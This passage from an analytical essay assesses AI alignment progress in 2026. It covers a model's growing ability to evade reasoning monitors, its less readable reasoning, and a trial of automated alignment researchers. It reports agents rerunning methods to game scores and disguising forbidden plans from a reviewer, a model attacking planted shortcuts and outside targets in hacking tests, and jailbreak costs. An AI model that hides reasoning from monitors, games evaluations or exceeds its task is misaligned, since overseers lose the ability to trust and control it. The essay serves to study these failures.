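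OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning inside text about something else, so evasion may be limited to tasks simple enough to do without written reasoning.

OpenAI doesn't know why Astra has more control over its reasoning. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning in training, and quite confident that the model's design isn't responsible. That design had already caused alarm because, as Fortune (2026) reported, Astra does part of its reasoning in a form other than natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues accused The Information, which broke the story, of causing undue alarm, and said that OpenAI had limited its use of such reasoning.

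Less readable reasoning weakens the evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol, because the monitor in the test of 54,218 tasks judged misbehaviour from the reasoning. Suppose both models misbehaved equally often and the monitor caught 90% of Sol's cases. Flags would still fall from 73 to 34 if it caught only 42% of Astra's. Nothing published suggests that the monitor's detection rate fell that much, and tests based on actions also favour Astra. In one, OpenAI planted a tempting shortcut outside a very difficult hacking task. Sol attacked it in 55% of runs and Astra in none. Still, if behaviour keeps improving while reasoning gets harder to read, good results will become less reliable.

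### Automated alignment researchers

Leike's plan needs AI systems that can do alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a trial of such systems on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), prompt injection and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods to reduce it in a small model, tried them and shared the results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

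On each test, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For instance, if the untrained model scores 40%, reaching 70% closes half of the gap to 100%. The researchers took the geometric mean of these shares across three to five tests, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one test unimproved.

The agents found a separate method to reduce each of the ten failures. The gains carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that the best method for reducing deception closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the best idea from human researchers. Twenty-eight people with experience in the field had supplied ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best of these after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference.

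Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people is uneven. The human researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The check on general ability was also weak. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by as much as 12 points, but the samples were too small to tell a drop of that size from chance.

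A second experiment was closer to what Leike has in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 had to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an automated audit. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scores 72%. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same kind of audit, and Anthropic's audits had not revealed in advance what Mythos 5 would do.

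A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly they reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance, though a few tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result. The agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the trial doesn't show what would happen with agents that were.

The researchers also published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). That title is more accurate, because every failure in the trial already had a name and a public test. Hubinger's hard cases have neither, and Leike's fuzzy tasks lack a reliable score. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Testing a remedy for those would take far longer than half an hour, so alignment could improve more slowly than ability, because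 feedback on ability comes faster.

A commenter on Leike's post argues that human science catches errors because different groups make different ones, whereas copies of one model may all make the same error. If three independent reviewers each miss 10% of faults, only 0.1% get past all three, but if the reviewers are copies with identical blind spots, the full 10% do. Hubinger, who favours automating this research, still thinks people have to work on the hard problems themselves, partly because the automated researcher has to be aligned before anyone can rely on it. Barak objects that companies won't wait for it and will keep using AI for more dangerous work in the meantime.

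### Observations that could change the estimate

An observation is useful here if it is much more likely in one case, easy or hard, than in the other. It also has to be specific enough that it could fail to occur. The table lists six proposed tests of this kind, and a result between the two thresholds would barely change the estimate. The thresholds are matters of judgement. The one for long tasks is based on the rise in OpenAI's success rate on jobs of four to eight hours, from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. If the odds of success grow by the same factor over the next seven months, the rate will reach about 66% in May 2027.

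| Problem | Position in late 2026 | Easier than it looks if | Harder than it looks if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning: finishing long tasks | OpenAI's agents succeed at 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks | The rate is above 80% in May 2027 | The rate is below 50% in May 2027 |
| Planning: goals learned in training | No public test of heavy training on months-long business tasks | Examiners with full access find no more concealed rule-breaking after such training than before | They find more, and ordinary audits miss it |
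| Agency: staying within the task | Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of simulated hacking runs that didn't mention the internet | OpenAI's next flagship does so in under 1%, and mentions being tested no more often | It does so in 12% or more, or improves only in runs where it mentions a test |
| Agency: readable reasoning | Monitors that read only the reasoning catch less with Astra than with earlier models | They catch at least as much with the next flagship as they did with Sol | They catch less than with Astra |
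| Safeguards: the strongest | Experts need roughly six or seven hours to find a universal jailbreak | By the end of 2027, the AI Security Institute has spent 100 expert hours on a leading model without finding one | At the end of 2027, its experts still break every leading model they test within ten hours |
| Safeguards: the weakest | FAR.AI puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $58 | By the end of 2027, the same method costs over $14,200 on the newest models from all four companies | It still costs under $1,000 on at least one |
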